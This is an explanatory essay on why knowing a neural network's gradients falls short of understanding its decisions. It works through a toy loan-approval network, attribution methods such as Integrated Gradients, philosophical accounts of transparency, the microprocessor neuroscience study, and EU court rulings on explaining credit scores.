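# Why knowing every gradient does not amount to understanding a neural network's decision

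## What is a gradient, and what can be read out of a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers, for instance the pixels of a photograph into one score for "cat" and another for "dog". How it does this depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by at each step. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the errors. A modern network can have billions of weights.

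Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on any input, as often as they like, and look at every intermediate number. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) admitted in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Wenke (2026), writing for the general public in the University of Bremen magazine article *Erklärbare KI*, says that the decision paths of neural networks can hardly be retraced.

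So a person can have all the numbers and still lack an explanation. Working through a small network by hand helps show what the numbers are.

### A network with eight weights

Suppose a lender sorts loan applications with a network that takes two inputs, the applicant's debt and monthly income, both in thousands of dollars. It has two outputs, a score for "refuse" and a score for "grant". Between inputs and outputs sits one hidden layer, a row of units that take their numbers from the inputs and pass their results on. This layer has two units, A and B, and each computes a weighted sum (the weights are invented for the illustration):

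- unit A: (1 × debt) + (−1 × income)
- unit B: (−1 × debt) + (4 × income)

Each unit then applies a ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The outputs are weighted sums of the two activations:

- refuse: (2 × A) + (−1 × B)
- grant: (0.5 × A) + (1 × B)

Large networks repeat this pattern. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a deep network as a chain of steps, each of which multiplies its input by weights, adds a constant (the bias, which is zero throughout this example), and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU.

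For an applicant who owes 3,000 dollars and earns 1,000 a month, unit A computes 3 − 1 = 2 and unit B computes −3 + 4 = 1. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU changes neither. The refuse score is 4 − 1 = 3 and the grant score is 1 + 1 = 2. These raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The powers are about 20.1 and 7.4, so "refuse" gets about 73%, "grant" gets about 27%, and the lender refuses the loan.

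Only the difference between the logits matters to softmax. Logits of 103 and 102 would give the same 73% and 27%.

The eight weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations 2 and 1 are specific to this applicant and are computed only when the network runs. A person can therefore study a network with or without running it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies networks without running them. It gives a language model only the weights, written out as text, and compares the task to reading a program. Most research on the insides of networks also uses activations.

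### Slopes, and how a computer finds them

A derivative is a slope. It measures how fast one number changes when another changes by a very small amount. A gradient is a list of these slopes, all for the same output.

If the applicant's debt rises by 0.01, or ten dollars, unit A rises by 0.01 and unit B falls by 0.01. The refuse logit gains 0.02 through A and another 0.01 through B, because B counts against refusal and has fallen. The logit rises by 0.03 in total, three times the increase in debt, so its slope with respect to debt is 3.

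The chain rule gives the same answer without any nudging. We multiply the slopes along each route from the input to the output, then add the results. For debt, the route through A contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the route through B contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1, which makes 3. For income, the routes contribute (−1) × 2 = −2 and 4 × (−1) = −4, which makes −6. ReLU multiplies each route by 1 if the unit's sum is positive and by 0 if it is negative. At exactly zero, ReLU has a corner and no slope, so software uses a conventional value, usually 0.

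A large network has too many routes to follow one by one. Backpropagation avoids this problem by working in two passes, which *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) sets out step by step. The forward pass runs the network and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the output and works towards the inputs, computing how sensitive the output is to each intermediate value and reusing that result for everything that feeds into it. The slopes are accurate to the precision of the machine's arithmetic. Finding the whole gradient of a single output typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function once, however many inputs there are.

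The alternative is to nudge the inputs one at a time, which takes one run of the network for each pixel and one for the original image (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). A picture of 100 by 100 pixels would need 10,001 runs. Gradients became a popular basis for explanations partly because they take so little compute and can be obtained without altering the network.

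### Three gradients that are easy to confuse

Training uses **the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights**. The loss measures how wrong the output was. Suppose the lender's records show that this applicant should have got the loan. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, here −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. Its slope with respect to the weight from unit A to "refuse", currently 2, is about 1.46. Raising this weight would increase the loss, so training lowers it, from 2 to about 1.85 with a step size of 0.1. Each of the other seven weights has its own slope. The applicant's data stay fixed while training changes the weights.

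**The gradient of an output with respect to the inputs**, or input gradient, measures how the output responds to small changes in the applicant's data while the network stays fixed. For the refuse logit it is the pair already computed, 3 for debt and −6 for income. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) was an early paper to use such slopes to explain single cases. One of its classifiers separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The slopes indicated that *Iris setosa* differed from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones, a difference that a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have obscured.

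Baehrens and colleagues took the slope of a probability, while Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who brought the method to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), took the slope of the logit. They also preferred logits when generating images to represent a class, because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. For the loan applicant, the slopes are about 0.69 and −1.87 for the probability of refusal, but 3 and −6 for the logit.

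The choice of output can also affect more than the gradient's scale. Adding six times the income to both logits changes the refuse logit's slope for income from −6 to 0 but leaves every applicant's probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the same is true of adding any function of the input to both logits, so anyone who reports "the gradient of the output" needs to specify which output.

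**The gradient of an output with respect to internal activations** measures how the output responds to small changes in the hidden units' activations. For the refuse logit, it is 2 for unit A and −1 for unit B. Backpropagation already computes these slopes on its way to the inputs. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for image networks, relies on them. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it picks a late layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids, and computes the slope of the class score with respect to each grid. It averages the slopes over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap.

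A small change to the loan network shows how the input gradient differs from the slopes for activations. If we double both weights going into unit A and halve both weights coming out of it, the unit's activation doubles from 2 to 4, but the halved weights cancel this and every applicant gets the same logits as before. The input gradient is still 3 and −6, but the slope for unit A drops from 2 to 1. The input gradient has a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs get equal results, whatever their internal arithmetic. Slopes for activations lack this property because they depend on the internal arithmetic.

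### Attributions, counterfactuals and interventions

An attribution scores how much each input feature or internal part mattered to an output. Many methods score features against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. One simple method multiplies each feature's slope by its distance from the baseline. If the baseline is no debt and no income, where the refuse logit is 0, debt scores 3 × 3 = 9 and income scores −6 × 1 = −6, which add up to the logit of 3.

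A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture that highlights the pixels said to matter. Simonyan and colleagues made theirs by taking the absolute value of each slope and keeping the largest value across each pixel's colour channels.

A counterfactual is a claim about what the output would have been if something had been different. Counterfactual explanations usually name a small change that would have reversed the decision, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines the ideal one as the closest possible world with a different result. Suppose a rejected loan applicant with an income of 1,000 dollars and a debt of 3,000 dollars would have got the loan with an income of 1,106 dollars or a debt of 2,714 dollars. The change in income is smaller in dollars, but the change in debt is smaller as a percentage, so which world is closer depends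 on how distance is measured. The idea of closest worlds comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies a strict form of it to classifiers, in which a counterfactual holds only if it is true in all of the closest worlds.

An intervention sets an input or internal value to one the experimenter chooses, then runs the rest of the network as usual. For this applicant, setting unit A to 0 and leaving unit B at 1 makes the refuse logit −1 and the grant logit 1, so the decision flips.

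### What "every gradient" can mean

"Knowing every gradient" has a narrow reading and a wide one. The narrow reading is knowing every derivative at one input. For the loan applicant, that means 24 numbers, because each of the two logits has a derivative with respect to each of two inputs, two activations and eight weights. These numbers describe the network at this applicant's input and very close to it.

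On the wide reading it means the derivatives at every possible input. In a ReLU network the slopes stay constant until some unit switches on or off, so the loan network needs only four entries for the refuse logit:

| Applicant | Units switched on | Slope for debt | Slope for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt between one and four times monthly income | A and B | 3 | −6 |
| Debt above four times monthly income | A | 2 | −2 |
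| Debt below monthly income | B | 1 | −4 |
| Possible only with negative amounts | neither | 0 | 0 |

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) recover a network's weights from the jumps in its gradient between regions. They illustrate this with a network of the same shape, two inputs and two hidden units. Moving from the second row of the table to the first changes the slopes by 1 and −4. Those are unit B's incoming weights, −1 and 4, multiplied by its outgoing weight to "refuse", −1. Their algorithm searches for such jumps, then uses some of the network's outputs to determine the signs. They proved that for networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights, the algorithm rebuilds a network that computes the same function. The number of queries it needs depends on how many hidden units there are, not how many inputs. They had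 no such proof for other networks, but fitting a copy to the observed gradients still took far fewer queries than fitting one to the predictions.

Slopes alone don't determine the overall level of the output, but a single known output is enough to fix it. The slopes along a path between two inputs add up to the difference between their outputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues based their attribution method on this fact. If the applicant's debt grows from 3,000 to 5,000 dollars, the refuse logit rises with a slope of 3 per thousand dollars until the debt reaches 4,000, and with a slope of 2 after that. The logit therefore rises by 5, from 3 to 8, and running the network on the new numbers also gives 8. Someone who knew every input gradient at every input, plus one output, could therefore work out the network's answer for any applicant, but someone with the weights could already do that.

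## If every number is known, what is still missing?

A model with 100 billion weights has 100 billion weight derivatives for a single output on a single input. Someone reading one per second, nonstop, would need more than 3,000 years to finish, and the next input would have a new set.

Size is only part of the problem. The loan network has 24 derivatives at any input, which a person can read in half a minute, and the full record of how it refused the applicant is also short. Every number in that record contributed to the refusal, but nothing in it indicates which numbers mattered most.

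A little algebra gives something more useful, a single rule for the whole network: refuse anyone whose debt exceeds about 2.7 times their monthly income. The number 2.7 doesn't appear among the weights, the activations or the 24 derivatives. It comes from the refuse logit minus the grant logit, which is (1.5 × A) − (2 × B). The network refuses when this difference is positive. With both units on, the difference equals (3.5 × debt) − (9.5 × income), which is positive when the debt is more than about 2.7 times the monthly income. Only unit A is on for applicants who owe more than four times their monthly income, so the refuse logit is always higher, and only unit B is on for those who owe less than one month's income, so the grant logit is always higher.

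The rule and the record describe the same computation at different levels. The rule covers every applicant in one sentence, but it leaves out the probabilities. For an applicant with an income of 1,000 dollars, the probability of refusal is 73% with a debt of 3,000 dollars and more than 99.9% with a debt of 10,000. A programmer looking for a mistake in the softmax step would need the record, and an applicant deciding how much debt to pay off would need the rule.

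The algebra was easy because two hidden units have only four on-off combinations. A hundred units can have as many as 2^100, or about 10^30, which is too many to list in a table.

### Kinds of transparency

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem with climate models and other large simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements, and suggested that a computation would in principle become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that a programmer can already read the logs after a run has finished, so speed isn't the obstacle. Checking every step of a long computation could take more than a lifetime. Even a person who managed it might not see how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each one contributed.

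Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a program and argues that knowing one does not guarantee knowing the others.

**Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. For the loan network, this means knowing the rule about 2.7 times the monthly income. An input gradient supplies at most a fragment of this knowledge. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input, and Creel says it provides a type of functional transparency for that one decision. An input gradient also describes a network near one input, so it seems to provide something similar.

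**Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. A diagram of the modules can provide this for ordinary software, but Creel argues that it would not be enough for a deep network, whose working parts are tiny, simple and very numerous. Gradients with respect to activations add some information about each part, but only for small changes, and they don't show what the parts accomplish together.

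**Run transparency** is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the data. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, a fault that nobody could find by reading the code. Gradients fit most naturally here because each set comes from running the network on a particular input. They can also reveal something about the training data. In a case that Creel also counts as run transparency, Google researchers used gradients to alter images until a network strongly recognised them as a given object. The resulting pictures of dumbbells included arms, and the researchers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

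Someone who has the weights of a fairly small network and a new image could trace every unit's response and predict how the network will classify the image. As Creel points out, they might still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed. In Humphreys's terms, the trace contains all the elements of the process but doesn't show which ones are relevant.

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for instance whether someone can prove that training will settle on a unique solution.

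The loan network is simulatable, because a person can do the sums in a minute or two. It is also decomposable, because unit A measures how far the debt exceeds one month's income and unit B measures how far it falls short of four months' income. Gradients don't give a large network either property. An input gradient lets a person estimate the outputs for very similar inputs, but it doesn't shorten the full calculation. A slope also doesn't show what a unit measures. For example, a person couldn't tell from the slope of 2 for unit A that A compares debt with income.

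Lipton writes that researchers do not understand how the training of deep networks works, and cannot guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem. Researchers lack this algorithmic transparency even though it is where gradients would seem to help most. Training uses gradients to update the weights, so a complete log of the loss gradients would account for every change to every weight.

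Lipton classifies gradient-based saliency maps as explanations made after the fact, which fall outside his three kinds of transparency. These maps are also local, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Even a gradient that is the same for every input can mislead. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so its coefficients are its input gradient everywhere. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. A plausible reason is that people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those indicators vaccination becomes a proxy for high risk. Someone who knew the exact coefficient could then wrongly conclude that vaccines raise the risk of flu.

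### A chip that engineers already understood

Neuroscientists face a related question as they record from more and more of the brain, which is whether complete data would be enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on a processor that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's early games console used a virtually identical processor.

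Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip running ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and record every transistor and wire.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers that it holds in small stores called registers. To add two numbers, it sends them to a circuit of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most computer science students learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover it.

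One method was to disable the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damage to parts of a brain, and check whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Those 186 transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, so it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". A different set of games would probably have given a different list.

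Other methods had similar problems:

- **Responses of single transistors.** The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five that Jonas and Kording present was directly related to setting that brightness.
- **Average activity in a region.** Groups of neighbouring transistors produced rhythms that looked like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.
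- **Influence between regions.** A statistical test of whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another found some real connections. It also missed one in Pitfall, from the store for the results of arithmetic to the other registers.
- **All transistors together.** A method that summarises the activity in a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip runs a program.

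Jonas and Kording had all the data but lacked a good idea of what to look for, and they concluded that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. They did not conclude that the chip was beyond the reach of experiment. They would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and someone who already suspected that it contained adders could have searched for them.

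A strong objection to the study is that a chip is a poor model of anything that learns. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Many programs can run on the same chip, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware", and learning keeps changing it. Another difference is that a small team designed the chip to exact specifications, while brains evolved.

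Neural networks also learn, so the objection applies to them. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, notes that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate so that game programmers need not think about transistors. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so it does not separate levels in this way. The post offers this as a guess at why researchers have found many units inside networks that track recognisable things, and can steer a network by changing them, while similar probing of a chip reveals so little. It still concludes that a neuroscientist cannot understand an LLM, if understanding means explaining how a network reaches an outcome as precisely as we can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

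Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, also prefers trained networks to chips as test subjects. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so a researcher can't steer an analysis towards the expected answer. Experimenters can also observe and change every unit, so they can't blame a failed explanation on missing data. Some popular ideas have already done badly in such tests. Neuroscientists have long paid special attention to cells that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus, but in artificial networks this selectivity mattered much less for performance than expected, and sometimes went with worse performance.

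The objection is a good reason not to use the chip study to predict how well a particular method will work on a neural network. The study still supports the narrower conclusion that Jonas and Kording's methods did not lead them to the explanation of a system that has a clear one, even though their record of the system was complete and accurate.

There may be no short explanation of a neural network. Lillicrap and Kording think that what a network has learned is unlikely to compress. Someone could read out all the training images and labels, they note, and the listener would still not grasp them as a whole. They hope instead to understand the network's objective, learning rule and architecture. Lindsay accepts that a satisfying description isn't guaranteed, but thinks it reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. Both could be right, since a description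 a thousand times shorter than a list of 100 billion weights could still be far too long for anyone to take in.

### What a court counts as an explanation

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

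An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency should hand over at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The Court of Justice instead gave her, in paragraph 58 of its judgment, a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Under paragraph 59, a company cannot meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must still explain its system if the system is complex.

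This standard protects the people a decision affects, but an engineer or auditor may well need the formula. The judgment does not indicate that the agency used a neural network, but the reasoning would also apply to one. A printout of every weight and derivative would fail for the same reason as the formula.

As well as being simple, the explanation must describe the procedure that the company "actually applied". The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the score it had sent CK. Researchers similarly ask for faithful explanations, which reflect what a system computes and do not merely look plausible. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

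In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice says that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant's two counterfactuals, a slightly higher income or a slightly lower debt, are explanations of this kind. The Court presented such explanations as acceptable but did not require them.

Later rulings have dealt with who can claim this right and what the explanation must contain. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling against a credit agency because the lower court had not established that any specific decision about the claimant relied on the agency's score, and the possibility of such a decision was not enough. A German regional court, LG Bayreuth, had been more generous to claimants in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im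 Einzelfall* (2025). If a business pays for an agency's scores, that court presumes that the scores decisively influenced the business's decision, unless someone shows otherwise.

In late 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden applied the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a 5,000-euro loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a score of 85.96%. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA may keep its formulas secret, but it must rank the applicant's data by their influence on the score and explain how changing individual items would alter it. The court therefore requires both a kind of attribution (the ranking) and a set of counterfactuals (the effects of changes). It allowed an appeal.

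## What does a gradient say about one decision?

The Wiesbaden court told SCHUFA to rank an applicant's data by their influence on the score. An input gradient seems to provide such a ranking with little computation. In the loan network, the refuse logit has a slope of 3 for debt and −6 for income, so the lender could report that income mattered twice as much as debt.

The slopes don't support the lender's report. They describe what a small change to the applicant's data would do, while the report is about how much the existing 3,000 dollars of debt contributed to the refusal. The slope for debt can be zero even when the debt contributed a lot to the refusal.

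### When either input is enough

Suppose a siren sounds if either of two smoke detectors is on. A small network can compute this from two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off":

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

With both detectors on, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. ReLU replaces it with 0, so the output is 1. The sum would stay negative after any small change to either input, so both slopes are zero. Switching off one detector brings the sum to exactly 0, and the output is still 1. Switching off both brings the sum to 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

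The two detectors together account for the whole output, yet each has a slope of zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network like this one to illustrate saturation, in which an input has already had its full effect, so more of it makes no difference. In its example, removing the inputs one at a time also gives each of them a score of zero. Removing them in pairs would find the joint cause here, but an image of 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs, and far more groups of three or four.

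Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with a single input. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the slope at 2 is zero. The plain gradient therefore fails a minimum standard they propose, called sensitivity, which requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

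Slopes can also change too abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). Its slope is 0 just below x = 10 and 1 just above it. Multiplying the slope by the input therefore makes the score for x jump from 0 to slightly more than 10, even though the unit's output hardly changes.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, uses the slopes at many inputs. It starts at a baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and collects the slopes along the way. The score for feature i is

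(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ sᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

where x is the input, b is the baseline, sᵢ is the slope of the output for feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, the score is the feature's average slope along the line, multiplied by the distance the feature travels.

For the siren, we can use the baseline (0, 0), where both detectors are off. The line from there to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 2α. This sum is positive for the first half of the line, where the function equals x1 + x2 and both slopes are 1. It is negative for the second half, where both slopes are 0. Each input therefore has an average slope of 0.5, which is multiplied by the input's change of 1 to give a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

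A linear model is a useful check on the formula. Its slopes are its weights w at every input, so the average slope is w and the scores are (x − b) × w. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mistakenly gives half this amount, (x − b) × w/2, because it multiplies w by α inside the integral. The slope of a linear model does not depend on α, and the halved scores would add up to only half of the change in output. The mistake doesn't affect which pixels a map highlights, because it scales every score by the same factor.

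Computing the scores takes little more than a loop. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total. They also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not distinguish such atoms.

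The scores still don't show how the features interact. The table compares the siren network with two others. In all three, both inputs are on and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Network | Output, both on | Output, one on | Output, none on | Slopes at (1, 1) | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
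| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Suppose three networks each use two detectors to control a siren. In the first, either detector is enough to sound it. In the second, each detector adds half of the output, and in the third, both are needed. Integrated Gradients gives each detector a score of 0.5 in all three networks, although the plain gradients happen to differ. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell whether switching off one detector would silence the siren. Theorists have proved more general limits of this kind. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, acknowledge that it does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

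They chose the straight line because no other single path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Switching on x1 first and then x2 would give x1 all the credit for the siren. Later work found counterexamples to their original, broader claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes these counterexamples and proves uniqueness from four other sets of requirements.

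Even with agreed requirements, some choices are a matter of taste. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is smaller all along the line from the baseline to the inputs. A method from economics switches the inputs on in every possible order and averages the results, giving each input a score of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

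### Compared with what?

The baseline matters at least as much as the path. If the siren's baseline is (0, 1), with the second detector already on, the output is 1 along the whole line and both scores are zero. If the baseline is (0.5, 0), both slopes are 1 for the first third of the line and 0 after that, so x1 scores 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and x2 scores 1 × 1/3, or about 0.33.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of the loan applicant's income score. If the baseline is no debt and no income, both hidden units stay on along the whole path to the applicant, so Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as slope times distance, 9 for debt and −6 for income. If the baseline is instead a successful applicant who owes 1,000 dollars and earns 2,000 a month, debt scores about 4.7 and income about 5.3, which add up to the difference of 10 between the two applicants' refuse logits. Income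 therefore lowers the refuse logit relative to the first baseline and raises it relative to the second. Both signs are correct, because earning 1,000 dollars a month is better than earning nothing and worse than earning 2,000.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for photographs and advise checking that the network's score for the baseline is near zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should report the ones behind it.

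The meaning of "zero" can depend on an arbitrary choice about how to record the data. Suppose the lender records income as the amount above 2,000 dollars a month, so that the applicant's income input changes from 1 to −1, and adjusts the biases to compensate. Every decision stays the same, and so does the slope of −6. But slope times input for income changes from −6 to (−6) × (−1) = 6.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues took a network that reads handwritten digits, subtracted 1 from every input pixel, and changed the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The original and modified networks both had an accuracy of 98.3%. The plain gradient gave identical maps for the two networks, but slope times input gave different ones. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the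 data, which moves with the shift. It gave different maps when the baseline was a fixed image of zeros.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant. Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and they could make the pattern appear in the heatmap of a digit. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would have left every distance and slope unchanged, so the experiment shows the risk of choosing a baseline by rule, not a fault in the integration. A user who doesn't know how the data were prepared may find it hard to choose a suitable baseline.

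### One function, many networks

All of these methods use slopes at one input or along one line. Someone who had the slopes at every input, plus one known output, could work out the network's output for any input, as the loan network illustrated. The slopes would still not determine how the network computes those outputs.

Here are two networks that compute the larger of two numbers, each with three hidden units:

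- first network: ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)
- second network: ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

In the first network, the first two units together pass on x2, whether it is positive or negative, and the third adds any amount by which x1 exceeds x2. The second network starts from x1 and adds any amount by which x2 exceeds x1. For the inputs 3 and 1, the hidden activations are 1, 0 and 2 in the first network and 3, 0 and 0 in the second. Both networks output 3, with slopes of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Their outputs and slopes also match at every other input, except at the corners where ReLU has no slope.

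The slopes of the output with respect to the hidden activations are also 1, −1 and 1 in both networks. But the third unit contributes differently to each output, since setting it to 0 changes the first network's output from 3 to 1 and leaves the second network's output at 3.

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes two less interesting differences that are easy to produce in any ReLU network. One is reordering the units in a layer. The other is the kind of rescaling that doubled unit A's activation in the loan network without changing any output. Milli and colleagues encounter this rescaling when they rebuild a network from its gradients. They assume that each unit's incoming weights have a length of 1, because how the original network divided the scale between incoming and outgoing weights cannot be recovered from the function.

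For some networks, a complete set of slopes would reveal the mechanism, apart from trivial differences in the weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* proves that, in a sizeable region of possible weight settings, reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function. Someone who knew the architecture and function of such a network could recover everything else about its weights. The two networks for the larger number are outside this region, because they have the same architecture and function but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, attributes a significant part of the redundancy in neural networks to changes that preserve the function.

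Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, measured how much such networks can differ internally. In networks with one hidden layer, they recorded how similar the hidden activations were for every pair of inputs. Networks with more units than they needed could compute exactly the same function and still have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. These patterns can differ more as the number of spare units grows.

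Some of this variation comes from units that contribute nothing to the output. Theiss and colleagues could shift the pattern by adding a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, which affects only the activations. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, and that features then count in proportion to what they contribute. So someone who knew a network's function and that training had favoured small weights could infer more about the inside of the network than someone who knew only the function.

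### One set of decisions, many gradients

Users of a classifier see its probabilities and decisions, which, as the loan network showed, do not fix the slopes of its logits. Srinivas and Fleuret derive this from the softmax formula for the probability of class i,

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

where the z's are the logits. Add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit. Each power becomes e^(zᵢ + g) = e^g × e^(zᵢ), so the factor e^g appears above the line and in every term below it, and cancels. The probabilities are unchanged for every input. The slopes of each logit, however, change by the slopes of g, and g can be any function at all.

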